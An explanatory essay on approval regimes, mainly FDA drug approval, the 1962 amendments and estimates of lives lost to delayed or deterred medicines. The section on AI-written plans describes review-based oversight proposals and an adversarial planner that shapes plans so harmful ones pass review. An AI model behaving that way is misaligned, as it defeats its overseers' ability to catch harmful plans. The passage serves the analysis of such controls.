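# The hidden cost of rejecting good proposals: drug approval, other licensing regimes and AI-generated plans

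## How an approval regime works and the two ways it can err

Under an approval regime, nothing of a given kind may go ahead until a reviewer has judged the evidence for it and given permission. Governments run such regimes for medicines, nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops, and hospitals and universities run them for research on human subjects. Here, a proposal means anything that needs such permission, such as a drug, a reactor design or a study protocol.

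A reviewer can err by approving a proposal that does more harm than good (a wrongful approval) or by refusing one that would have done more good than harm (a wrongful rejection). The victims of a wrongful drug approval are identifiable patients with medical records, while a wrongful rejection usually leaves no record of whom it harmed. Critics of drug regulation use the term "invisible graveyard" for the people who died because a useful medicine came late or never came. Economists and doctors have argued since the 1970s about how many such deaths there have been. More recently, some AI safety researchers have suggested that AI systems should submit their plans for review before anyone acts on them, which raises the same worry that reviewers will reject good proposals.

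### The path of a new medicine in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines firms may sell in the United States. The sponsor, as the agency calls the firm developing a drug, first tests it in the laboratory and in animals. The sponsor must then apply to begin human trials, and the application must include the animal data, manufacturing details, trial protocols and information about the doctors who will run the trials. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, the agency has 30 days to review the application. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for instance, volunteers would face unreasonable risk, but holds are rare.

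Human trials then run in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months to find out how much the body tolerates, and about 70 per cent of drugs go on to Phase 2. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years, and about a third of drugs go on to Phase 3. There, researchers try to show that the drug helps, in trials with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and 25 to 30 per cent of drugs succeed. At these rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. About 77 of the 100 drop out before Phase 3 begins, long before the FDA would receive an application to sell them.

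That application contains everything the sponsor knows, from the first animal study to the last trial. FDA staff take up to 60 days to decide whether it is fit to review. Under the timetable in FDA's *Step 4*, they then have six to ten months to reach a decision. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists each review their own part. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and others inspect the factory. Sometimes the agency asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it usually follows. The team then makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. An older FDA guide explains that no drug is free of side effects, so a drug counts as safe at this stage if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

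If a drug falls short, the agency sends the sponsor a "complete response letter" that sets out the problems, such as an unexpected side effect, weak evidence that the drug works, or a factory that isn't ready. The sponsor can ask for a hearing, fix the problems and resubmit, or withdraw. Whether the rejection becomes final therefore depends partly on whether the sponsor thinks another attempt is worth the money.

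The FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after it approves a drug, because a trial of 3,000 people can miss a rare side effect. For serious illnesses without a satisfactory treatment, it grants "accelerated approval" based on indirect evidence, such as a fall in the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, on condition that the sponsor keeps studying the drug. If those studies don't confirm that the drug helps patients, the agency can withdraw approval.

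How much evidence the FDA requires to approve a drug is currently somewhat unsettled. The patient guide still calls for two large controlled trials. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be enough; Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad one of his deputies. Congress had allowed approval on that basis since 1997, and practice had changed well before the announcement, though AP (2026) reported it as the end of a longstanding standard. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 on the most common number of studies supporting a new drug was one. Both officials have since left. The agency's revised draft guidance treats a single trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine basis for approval but not the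 default, as lawyers noted in Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026).

### What changed in 1962

Congress built this system in stages. From 1938, a sponsor had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The agency had at most 180 days to reject an application.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 because he thought firms were using exaggerated claims to sell slight variants of old drugs at high prices, and that doctors, who did not pay for the drugs, believed the claims too easily. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted on this complaint alone. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in the children of European women who had taken it while pregnant, prompted Congress to act. Peltzman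 judged that the resulting law cost patients far more than it saved them.

The FDA kept thalidomide off the US market under the law in force before the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments. But that law barely regulated testing, so the manufacturer had been able to give the drug to American doctors for experimental use. The amendments put clinical trials under FDA control. They also required proof of efficacy, meaning that a drug does what its maker claims. This requirement responded to Kefauver's worry about waste. The amendments also removed the time limit on the agency's decision.

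Removing the time limit changed what happens when the FDA has not made a decision. Under the old rule, a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected in time. Since 1962, a drug has had to stay off the market until the FDA finds it both safe and effective, however long that takes. Only the newer rule is an approval regime in the full sense, and under it a delay has the same effect on patients as a rejection while it lasts.

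### The table of errors

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 proposals, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. The reviewer doesn't know which are good and has to judge from the evidence. The figures below are invented, but any approval regime has some number of proposals in each of the same four groups: good ones approved, good ones rejected, bad ones approved and bad ones rejected.

| | Good proposals (60) | Bad proposals (40) |
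|---|---|---|
| Approved (49) | 45 correct approvals | 4 wrongful approvals |
| Refused (51) | 15 wrongful rejections | 36 correct rejections |

People often confuse two different rates for each kind of error. This reviewer refuses 15 of the 60 good proposals, or 25 per cent, but 15 of the 51 refusals are mistakes, or 29 per cent. The two rates can differ much more with a different mix of proposals. If only 10 of the 100 had been good, a reviewer who refused good and bad proposals at the same rates would have refused two or three good ones among 83 or 84 refusals, so nearly every refusal would have been correct. One therefore can't judge a regime by how often its refusals are correct without knowing what share of the proposals were good.

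A stricter rule generally moves proposals from the top row to the bottom row in both columns. For the right-hand column, Prasad and Makary calculate that a firm testing an inert substance will get a favourable result by luck in about 250 of 10,000 trials. Requiring two successful trials reduces the figure to about 6 in 10,000, because the firm would have to be lucky twice. Prasad and Makary do not do the same calculation for the left-hand column. If a drug that works has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in any one trial, its chance of succeeding in two is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Requiring the second trial therefore cuts wrongful approvals of inert drugs by a factor of 40 and nearly doubles wrongful rejections of working ones, from 10 in 100 to 19. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many drugs of each kind firms test and how much harm each mistake does.

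Two critiques of the FDA use the labels "Type I" and "Type II" error in opposite ways. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* calls allowing a harmful drug a "Type 1" error and refusing a beneficial one a "Type 2" error. *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, by the economist Walter Williams (2018), makes much the same case against the agency but calls refusing or delaying a good drug a Type I error. Either usage can be justified, because a Type I error is the rejection of a true starting assumption, and people can start from different assumptions. The analysts of a clinical trial normally assume that the drug does nothing, so they make a Type I error by approving a useless drug. The first essay follows this convention. Someone who starts by assuming that the drug is safe and effective makes a Type I error by turning a good one away. The names "wrongful approval" and "wrongful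 rejection" avoid this confusion because they don't depend on a starting assumption.

### Rejection, delay and deterrence

The table has a cell for good proposals that a reviewer refuses, but good proposals can also be lost in two ways that the cell doesn't include.

The first is delay, which means approving a good proposal later than the evidence required. A delayed drug still counts among the 45 correct approvals, although some patients will have gone without it in the meantime. Time spent in a queue is delay because it produces no evidence, unlike time spent on a three-year trial. The average FDA review took about seven months in the late 1950s, according to Grabowski and Vernon's 1977 paper *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*. By the early 1980s the average was more than two and a half years, according to Henry Miller, who then headed an FDA review team.

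Deterrence is the loss of good proposals that nobody ever makes, because approval costs too much or is too uncertain. The table leaves these out because all 100 of its proposals were submitted. Peltzman argues that the 1962 amendments could reduce the flow of new drugs directly, when the FDA judged a drug ineffective and the manufacturer disagreed, and indirectly, when firms reacted to the cost of producing the extra information. Grabowski and Vernon compared the United States with Britain and estimated that tighter regulation had by itself roughly doubled the cost of bringing a new drug to the American market. They chose a second country because some people blamed the rising cost on a shortage of promising research ideas, which would have affected both countries alike. Costs rose in both, but more in the United States.

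In practice the three kinds of loss overlap, and outsiders often can't tell which has occurred. When a sponsor receives a complete response letter asking for another large trial, Prasad and Makary estimate that the trial will cost between 30 and 150 million dollars. If the sponsor runs the trial and the drug is good, patients get it late. If the sponsor gives up, the letter has had the effect of a rejection, and other firms with similar compounds may decide not to try. Grabowski and Vernon counted 28 drugs that American laboratories had discovered and that went on sale in Britain between 1972 and 1974. Six reached the United States later than Britain, which looks like delay. Another 12 had not arrived by the time of the count, and the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the FDA had refused them, was still reviewing them or had never received an application.

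The loss from rejecting a good proposal depends on the next-best alternative. Suppose a disease strikes 10,000 people a year, and 10% survive without treatment, 25% with the existing treatment and 30% with a new drug. If regulators reject the new drug, patients will still get the existing treatment, so the loss is 500 lives a year. If a rival firm brings out an equally good drug two years later, the total loss is 1,000 lives. If there were no existing treatment, the loss would be 2,000 lives a year.

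The choice of comparison also affects the evidence. A sponsor that tests the new drug against no treatment will report a gain of 20 in 100, four times what patients would really get from it. Something similar does happen. Prasad and Makary concede that critics have faulted the FDA for letting manufacturers test new drugs against older ones that American patients no longer take. An inflated gain makes a wrongful approval more likely, and it also exaggerates later estimates of the harm done by a refusal.

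### Plans written by AI

Two AI safety proposals, David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) and Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023), would put the plans of AI systems under a regime of this sort. Both start from the idea that a single powerful agent doesn't have to do a whole job. One system proposes plans, a reviewer judges them, and something else carries out those that pass. In Drexler's version, several AI models draft and criticise competing plans, and people choose among them. Dalrymple wants the reviewer to check a plan against a formal model of the world and a formal statement of what people want. In both proposals, the planner roughly corresponds to the drug company and the reviewer to the FDA. The loss from refusing a good plan is the difference between what it would have achieved and what people achieve without it.

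A fallible planner makes mistakes but isn't trying to get bad plans approved, while an adversarial planner shapes its plans so that harmful ones pass review. The table of errors applies to both, but the figures in its right-hand column are more likely to hold over time with a fallible planner. A reviewer who catches 36 of a fallible planner's 40 bad plans this month can expect to catch about as many next month. An adversarial planner that learned which four got through would send more like those. Drug reviewers face a mild form of this problem, so inspectors look for falsified data. According to the FDA's older guide, there were 300 to 400 inspections of trial investigators a year, and about 3 per cent found deviations serious enough to call for official action. But a dishonest sponsor can falsify a trial's records without being able to make the molecule behave better while researchers are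 watching. An adversarial planner has more control, because it writes the plan under review and may also write the case for approving it.

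## Estimates of what drug approval rules have cost in lost and late medicines

Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived under a different drug law, so estimating the loss means comparing American patients with some other group. Peltzman compared Americans after the 1962 amendments with Americans before them, and the pharmacologist William Wardell compared Americans with the British. Other researchers have studied which drugs firms choose to develop, and some campaigners have multiplied years of delay by deaths per year. The estimates range from the equivalent of a modest tax on prescriptions to more than a hundred million deaths, mostly because researchers and campaigners assume different things about what would have happened under other rules.

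### Peltzman's calculation

Peltzman first counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single compound not sold before. Firms introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell more steeply, from 298 a year to 94.

To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, he needed to know how many drugs firms would have introduced without it. He assumed that firms want some total number of drugs on the market, N*, which grows with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between that target and the number of drugs already there, N:

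new drugs in a year = k × (N* − N)

He fitted this equation to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about 0.67, so firms closed roughly two thirds of the gap each year. The equation accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in those years, including a slump from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the amendments. When he put in the prescription and spending figures for the years after 1962, the equation gave about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than firms introduced. He attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

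Peltzman next estimated the value of the missing drugs. Economists measure what buyers gain from a product by its consumer surplus, which is the most they would have paid for it minus what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $10 for a prescription that cost $4 gains $6. To add up these gains, Peltzman estimated how much of a new drug people would buy at each price. He compared new drugs' share of prescriptions within their class, such as tranquillisers, with their price relative to older drugs in the class. New entities launched in 1960–62 took an average of 10.7 per cent of prescriptions in the classes they entered. Those launched in 1964–69 took 6.4 per cent, though their relative price had hardly changed.

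If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, buyers' surplus is half the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the actual price, multiplied by the quantity sold. The drugs introduced in a typical year before the amendments gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year, compared with $9.9 million for those introduced in a typical year afterwards. Each year's shortfall in new drugs therefore cost buyers $42 million a year.

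Because a drug stays useful for a long time, Peltzman treated the $42 million as an annual loss that never ends. At a 10 per cent discount rate, roughly the long-run return on shares, that loss has a present value of $420 million. Buyers would lose another $420 million with each year under the amendments, because each year brought fewer new drugs than there would otherwise have been.

This would overstate the loss if many of the missing drugs had been useless, as Kefauver suspected. Peltzman reasoned that doctors misled by advertising would prescribe a new drug heavily at first and then give up on it, so he looked at sales four years after launch. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of their markets after both one year and four, and their relative price fell only a little. Demand for drugs approved under the new law fell slightly less. He assumed that the whole difference arose because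 doctors found the older drugs worse than advertised. Even on that assumption, he estimated that $0.4 million was wasted in the first year, against a genuine benefit of $43 million. His totals, after subtracting waste, were as follows.

| Value of one year's new drugs (millions of dollars, 1970 market) | Before the amendments | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the benefits last for ever | 491.0 | 82.4 | 408.6 |
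| If the benefits last 15 years | 397.3 | 67.3 | 330.0 |

He added about $50 million a year because older drugs faced fewer new competitors and so cost slightly more. Americans were spending about $5 billion a year on prescriptions, and he compared the net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on them. He warned readers to treat the estimates as orders of magnitude.

### Did the law cause the whole decline?

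FDA officials told Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline Peltzman described had begun before 1962, an exchange the political scientist David Seidman describes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). They were right, but Peltzman's equation does reproduce the earlier slump. However, 15 observations are few for an equation with three explanatory variables, and he had to extend it eight years beyond the data. The equation also leaves out the state of science. If chemists were running out of easy discoveries, or if thalidomide had made firms and doctors more cautious regardless of what Congress did, he would have attributed those effects to the law.

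His own footnotes contain signs that drugs were getting harder to find. Research spending per new drug was already rising by 14.8 per cent a year before 1960, when firms did not yet have to prove to the FDA that a drug worked. But actual spending per drug in the late 1960s was still about twice what he projected from that trend. Grabowski and Vernon's comparison with Britain, described above, also suggested that regulation had doubled the cost.

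A shortage of ideas would have reduced the number of new drugs in Britain too, so the comparison with Britain is probably the best evidence that the law mattered. The United States got 1.13 new entities for every one in Britain in 1960–61, and 0.52 in 1966–71. This is a relative fall of 54 per cent, while the equation implies a shortfall of 66 per cent for the same years. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the effect, because most firms that launched drugs in Britain also sold in the United States, and American testing costs could put them off developing a drug for either market.

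FDA officials also argued that he had counted the wrong thing, since the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. He answered that judgements of importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a statistically significant change.

Peltzman's choice of sample makes this dispute harder to settle. He left out newly invented classes of drugs because they contained no older drugs to compare with the new ones. This excluded diuretics and oral contraceptives, which had some of the biggest successes of the period. Without those two classes, the share of prescriptions going to a year's important new drugs fell by nearly two thirds, from 1.58 per cent before the amendments to 0.57 per cent afterwards. With them, it fell by a third, from 1.77 to 1.18 per cent. Peltzman put the difference down to research done before the law took effect,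 noting that the share was only 0.36 per cent in 1967–70. He may well have been right, but eight years of data were too few to be sure.

### Could doctors tell which drugs worked?

The estimate of waste depends on the assumption that doctors learn what a drug is worth within four years. Peltzman acknowledged choosing four years partly because a longer period would have left him with too few post-1962 drugs.

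Seidman explains that a doctor isn't an ordinary customer, because the patient leaves the choice to the doctor, who can't learn much from individual patients without a large controlled experiment. If most people with a complaint get better anyway, a useless pill will appear to work, and doctors may go on prescribing it for decades. Steady sales could therefore mean that new drugs were mostly good or that doctors never noticed the bad ones. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, made a similar point when he cited a drug that doctors prescribed often but most experts thought they should rarely use.

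Peltzman tried to get round this by looking at the judgements of better-informed buyers. Hospitals often had committees to choose their drugs. In the first year, drugs introduced in 1960–62 made up 5.6 per cent of hospital sales in their classes, against 14.0 per cent outside hospitals. After four years the gap had narrowed to 11.8 against 13.6 per cent, so he concluded that the committees had been slow rather than that ordinary doctors had been fooled. He also checked the lists of drugs that two states would pay for under public assistance. California listed 43 per cent of the entities introduced between 1946 and 1962 but only 29 per cent of those introduced between 1964 and 1970. In Illinois the shares were 31 and 27 per cent. If the FDA had been screening out poor drugs, one would expect the states to list a larger share of the later ones.

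The evidence most favourable to the FDA came from the American Medical Association's drug handbook. Peltzman reviewed its entries for new chemical entities and marked down any drug the handbook described as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper one.

| Entities with a handbook entry | Introduced 1960–62 | Introduced 1964–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness in doubt | 8 | 2 |
| No better than a cheaper drug | 8 | 7 |
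| Effective | 64 | 85 |

New drugs of doubtful effectiveness fell from about 2.7 a year to 0.3, or nearly 90 per cent, while effective ones fell from about 21 a year to 12, or 43 per cent. This suggests that the FDA was screening out a larger share of doubtful drugs than of effective ones, although with so few drugs the pattern could be chance (Peltzman put the risk at about 7 per cent). On pessimistic assumptions, he estimated that buyers wasted $17.3 million a year on each year's new drugs before the amendments and $3.4 million afterwards. Even if the earlier waste had continued for ever, preventing it would have been worth at most $173 million, well below his estimate of the benefits lost.

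His estimate of the benefits is sensitive to how strongly buyers react to price. He calculated this in two ways, got answers that differed by a factor of about ten, and used a figure halfway between them. His formula gives a loss of about $23 million a year with one answer and about $260 million with the other, so his $42 million is near the low end. At 10 per cent, even the lowest figure comes to $230 million, which is still more than the waste. The conclusion that buyers lost on balance is therefore more certain than the figure of $330–400 million, provided that one accepts the rest of the method.

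Seidman reports that an economist on the staff of a government panel that reviewed drug regulation in the 1970s was even more cautious, concluding that the evidence did not allow a firm judgement about the amendments' overall effect on consumers.

### The missing estimate of safety

Peltzman left safety out of the 1973 paper. Seidman reports that Peltzman elsewhere compared the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of getting major advances late. He thought the amendments had not yet made drugs significantly safer or delayed an extraordinary advance, but he suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of disaster in return for faster progress. An FDA witness objected, saying he did not know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs.

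The manufacturer distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to about 1,200 American doctors for experimental use. Around 20,000 patients took the drug, of whom 624 were reported to be pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had received it this way. Congress introduced controls on testing in 1962 to prevent such cases, but the 1973 calculation gives those controls no value.

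Critics of the FDA doubt that the controls achieved much. A Cato Institute (2024) article reports that its authors know of no published study showing that drugs are safer today than in the thalidomide era. The lack of such a study is weak evidence either way. If a disaster on the scale of thalidomide happens once in a generation, comparing the decades before and after a law would be unlikely to detect a change in the risk. The controls also benefited patients in trials by giving them a right to know that a drug was experimental.

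### Wardell and the drug lag

Wardell avoided having to predict what American firms would have done by comparing the United States with Britain. He sorted the drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 by whether patients could get them in the United States, in Britain or in both. The drug lag is how much later a medicine reaches patients in one country than in another. Wardell assumed that the two countries had regulated drugs in much the same way before 1962 and had then diverged.

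Britain was well ahead in the number of new drugs, but that would have been no advantage if the extra drugs were poor. So Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and concluded that Americans should generally have had them. In his survey of doctors, the British considered the drugs important, while most of the Americans hadn't heard of them, and those who had usually wanted them. I would put less weight on the survey than on the review, because people tend to value the treatments they are used to. Finally, he compared the harm that new drugs had done in Britain with the good. The harm was small, and he concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious.

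Wardell wanted to keep a regulator, while Peltzman thought Congress should repeal the amendments. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna argued that doctors should make more of the decisions for individual patients. Wardell proposed that the FDA release drugs earlier, at first perhaps only to hospitals able to monitor them, and track their effects more closely afterwards.

At the 1973 hearings Henry Simmons, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, testified that Americans lacked no significant drug "known to be safe and effective". As Seidman points out, this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA would hardly describe a drug that way if it thought the evidence too weak for approval. The FDA's better argument was that any lag came from requiring proper trials instead of relying on doctors' impressions, and that the trials were worth the wait, though it didn't try to measure whether they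 were.

By September 1974 the FDA had changed its position. Richard Crout, Simmons's successor, told senators that some drugs available only abroad offered potential gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience. He called any lag an inevitable result of the standards in the law, but opposed repealing them. Part of the lag came from a single official. FDA staff told Seidman that he had been able to block heart drugs and distrusted whatever the companies told him. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Wardell himself testified in 1974 that the FDA had improved markedly.

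### Practolol and the 10,000 lives

The best-known estimate of deaths from the drug lag concerns practolol, a beta-blocker that the British company ICI put on sale in 1970. Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload. When Nelson challenged Peltzman to name a significant drug that British patients had and Americans lacked, Peltzman mentioned two, including practolol. Americans already had another beta-blocker, propranolol, but it was unsuitable for many people with asthma or heart failure, some of whom could take practolol. Critics of the FDA later credited Wardell with an estimate that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year by preventing deaths among people who had already had a heart attack.

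From 1974, British doctors reported that some patients who had taken practolol for months or years had developed dry, scarred eyes, and that some of them had lost their sight. In others, the lining of the abdomen thickened and could obstruct the bowel. ICI withdrew the drug from general use in 1975. If the FDA had approved it a few years before that, some American patients would have suffered the same injuries.

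The dates also make the 10,000 figure hard to defend. The trial of about 3,000 heart attack survivors that found fewer deaths from heart disease among those taking practolol appeared in 1975, the year of the withdrawal. Before then, doctors had mostly prescribed the drug for angina and irregular heartbeats. If the United States had approved it in 1971, for example, doctors would have had little reason to give it to heart attack survivors, whose lives make up the estimate.

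The figure is more plausible as an estimate for beta-blockers in general. In a large American trial of propranolol in heart attack survivors, which reported in the early 1980s, 7.2 per cent of patients on the drug died over about two years, against 9.8 per cent on a placebo. At that rate, doctors would have to treat about 385,000 people to save 10,000. But propranolol had been on sale in the United States since the late 1960s for other heart conditions, and doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, so it was the next-best alternative to practolol for most patients. American patients mainly lacked proof that any beta-blocker improved survival after a heart attack, and approving practolol would not have supplied it.

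A better criticism of the FDA is that it was slow to act on the evidence. It approved the beta-blocker timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, the year a Norwegian trial showed a large fall in deaths. Critics argue that the trials of the mid-1970s were convincing enough, which would make the delay several years long. That is a reasonable argument about how much evidence to require, but the practolol case can't settle it.

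The drug lag has since become harder to see. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, reported on a study that measured the time from the first human trial to a decision on insurance coverage for drugs approved between 2014 and 2024. The median was 9.3 years in the United States, 8.9 in Germany, 9.8 in Switzerland and 11.1 in France. These times include the wait for coverage as well as for approval, and they don't show which country's patients got a given drug first. The study included only approved drugs, so it can't show whether all four countries are losing drugs that firms never develop.

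### Drugs that firms never develop

Comparing countries can't reveal the loss of a drug that no country has. One reason to expect such losses is that much of the cost of approval is the same however many patients a drug has, so a firm can recover it more easily on a widely used drug than on one for a rare disease. Seidman cites the paperwork of one firm, Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. The page count had already jumped by 1962, the year Congress passed the amendments, so the law can't account for all of the growth.

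Peltzman found signs that firms had responded in this way. Before the amendments, important new drugs entered markets that accounted for an average of 1.82 per cent of all prescriptions, and afterwards the average was 3.49 per cent. Congress later tried to compensate with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave tax relief and exclusive selling rights to firms that developed drugs for diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, treats the act as an admission that the rules deter good drugs, and argues for reducing or eliminating them for all patients. The act does suggest that Congress saw a problem, but it increased the reward for developing these drugs without changing the standard of proof.

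In the best-known modern study of deterrence, published in 2015, the economists Eric Budish and Heidi Williams and the legal scholar Benjamin Roin looked at the length of cancer trials. A firm usually patents a compound before testing it in people, and the patent runs for 20 years from filing. If the firm has to show that the drug extends life, the trial will take longer when patients have longer to live. Suppose a drug for advanced cancer needs a three-year trial and a drug for early cancer needs a twelve-year trial. The drug for early cancer may do more good, but the firm will have nine fewer years to sell it without competition.

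Budish, Roin and Williams found that firms ran fewer trials on cancers whose patients survived longer. This could also be because early cancers are harder to treat or because there is less demand for new treatments, so they compared private trials with publicly funded ones, where patents matter less. The private trials focused more on patients with short life expectancies. They also looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted evidence from blood and bone marrow tests without waiting to see how long patients live. For these cancers, the shortage of research on patients with good survival prospects was largely absent. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because firms had avoided long trials.

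This is stronger evidence of deterrence than a count of drugs before and after a law, because the comparison with blood cancers helps separate the effect of trial length from that of scientific difficulty. But it doesn't show that the FDA asks for too much evidence. The loss arises because patents run during long trials, and Congress could reduce it by starting the patent term at approval. Accepting measures that give results sooner would also help, if they predict survival. The 890,000 figure is an extrapolation that depends on a guess at how much longer patients would have lived if firms had done the missing research.

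### Adding up the deaths

Estimates of the harm from delay usually start from drugs already known to work. CancerNetwork describes a typical calculation, covering treatments for ten types of cancer that went through Phase 3 trials between 2001 and 2015. The researchers multiplied the number of people who die each year from the relevant form of the disease by the median gain in survival. If 30,000 people a year die of a cancer and a drug gives them four more months, 10,000 years of life are lost for each year of delay. This assumes that every patient would get the drug and would benefit as much as the patients in the trial. It also treats a year spent on trials like a year spent in a queue, though doctors learn only from the trials whether the drug extends life and by how much.

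Totals for the whole period since 1962 are much less certain. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* concedes that it is hard to estimate how many deaths the rules have caused.

A recent self-published calculation puts the number of deaths caused by late drug approval at 102 million between 1962 and 2024, with a range from 37 million to 214 million. It uses an average of 8.2 years between a drug passing its first safety tests and the FDA approving it, and counts the people who died during those years of diseases that the drug could later treat. The total is presented as a lower bound because it leaves out drugs that firms never developed.

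The most important assumption is that all 8.2 years are delay, although they include the Phase 2 and 3 trials. The total is roughly proportional to the length of the delay, with each year adding about 12.4 million deaths. Applying the same method to only the FDA's own review, which takes up to about a year under its current timetable, would give around 12 million deaths, about an eighth as many.

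The calculation also assumes that patients would get the successful drugs at the end of Phase 1, when nobody yet knows which drugs will succeed. The consultancy Alacrita reports in *Drug Discovery* that 6.7 per cent of drugs entering Phase 1 eventually win approval and that 47 per cent get through Phase 1, a lower share than in the FDA's guide. On those figures, only about one in seven of the drugs available at that point would go on to be approved. Patients would have had to choose among all seven, and some would have given up an existing treatment to take one of the six that would not be approved. An estimate of the lives saved by earlier access would have to subtract the harm done by those six and account for the chance that, without the later trials, doctors would never have identified the good one.

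The total also includes deaths outside the United States. A figure of 102 million over 62 years is about 1.6 million deaths a year, which is plausible only for the whole world, and the calculation uses the World Health Organization's global data. An American law can't be responsible for all of these deaths, because many of the people lived in countries with their own regulators or could not have afforded a new drug for years after its approval.

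The same document adds 416 million future deaths, assuming that the approval rules have delayed the eradication of disease by the same 8.2 years. That is about 51 million deaths for each year of delay, compared with roughly 60 million deaths a year from all causes. The estimate holds only if medicine will eventually prevent most deaths and efficacy trials will have delayed that by 8.2 years.

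## Why the cost of rejecting good proposals goes uncounted

Economists, doctors and campaigners made the estimates described so far. The FDA collects reports of harm from the drugs it has approved, but it doesn't publish a matching estimate of how many people died waiting for it to approve those drugs. Part of the reason is that nobody can tell which patients died because they couldn't get a drug, so people rarely blame officials for those deaths. A drug that stays off the market also produces little new evidence about its effects, so even an official who wanted to count the losses would find it hard.

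### Patients nobody can name

A woman who had taken thalidomide and gave birth to a child with deformed limbs could find out what had caused the deformity. When a man dies of a heart attack, his family can blame the FDA only if they know that a better drug existed and was waiting for approval. Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Deadly Overcaution* (around 1990) that hardly any family knows this, because people don't follow drug applications or pharmaceutical news from abroad.

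At the death rates in the propranolol trial described above, 98 of every 1,000 untreated heart attack survivors would die, and the drug would have saved 26 of them. Nobody could identify those 26, so even a well-informed family couldn't be sure that the drug would have saved their relative.

Kazman wanted officials to publish totals instead. When the FDA approved misoprostol in 1988, its commissioner, Frank Young, said that the drug should save lives. It prevents the stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers, which were killing an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. The drug reportedly prevented 94 per cent of these ulcers, and the review took nine and a half months, so Kazman calculated that 8,000 to 15,000 people might have died during the review. He conceded that many patients would never take the drug, but argued that whatever level of use it eventually reached,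 it would have got there nine and a half months sooner without the review.

The 94 per cent was too high for estimating deaths, because it measured the reduction in ulcers, and most ulcers never cause a dangerous bleed. In 1995 Fred Silverstein and colleagues reported that misoprostol reduced serious complications by about 40 per cent in a trial of more than 8,800 arthritis patients. With that figure, Kazman's method gives 3,000 to 6,000 deaths. His estimate for streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, is better supported because researchers had measured the drug's effect on deaths. Hospitals admitted about 700,000 heart attack patients a year, 9 per cent of them died there, and the drug reduced those deaths by 18 per cent. If every patient had received it, the drug would have saved about 11,000 lives a year, or 22,000 over a two-year review.

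In 1989 Kazman asked Young whether the FDA could do such calculations. Young agreed that they were possible but thought others should do them, because the agency was already struggling to meet its deadlines.

### Blame for approving and blame for refusing

In 1974 the FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, gave the best-known account of the pressure on the agency. He said he couldn't find one case in its history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but hearings to criticise approvals "have been so frequent that we aren't able to count them". He thought FDA staff had learned that approving a drug was more likely to get them criticised than refusing one, and that the pressure to refuse drugs was increasing.

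Kazman built his case on this remark. An official who approves a drug with an unexpected side effect can expect headlines and hearings, while one who asks for another year of data can expect neither. Kazman therefore thought a bigger budget or better staff wouldn't make the FDA less cautious. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes the same argument in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by FEE, a free-market foundation.

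*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, the former head of an FDA review team. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria after only four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. The example shows a motive for delay, but this delay did little harm, because the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, and diabetics had insulin from animals in the meantime.

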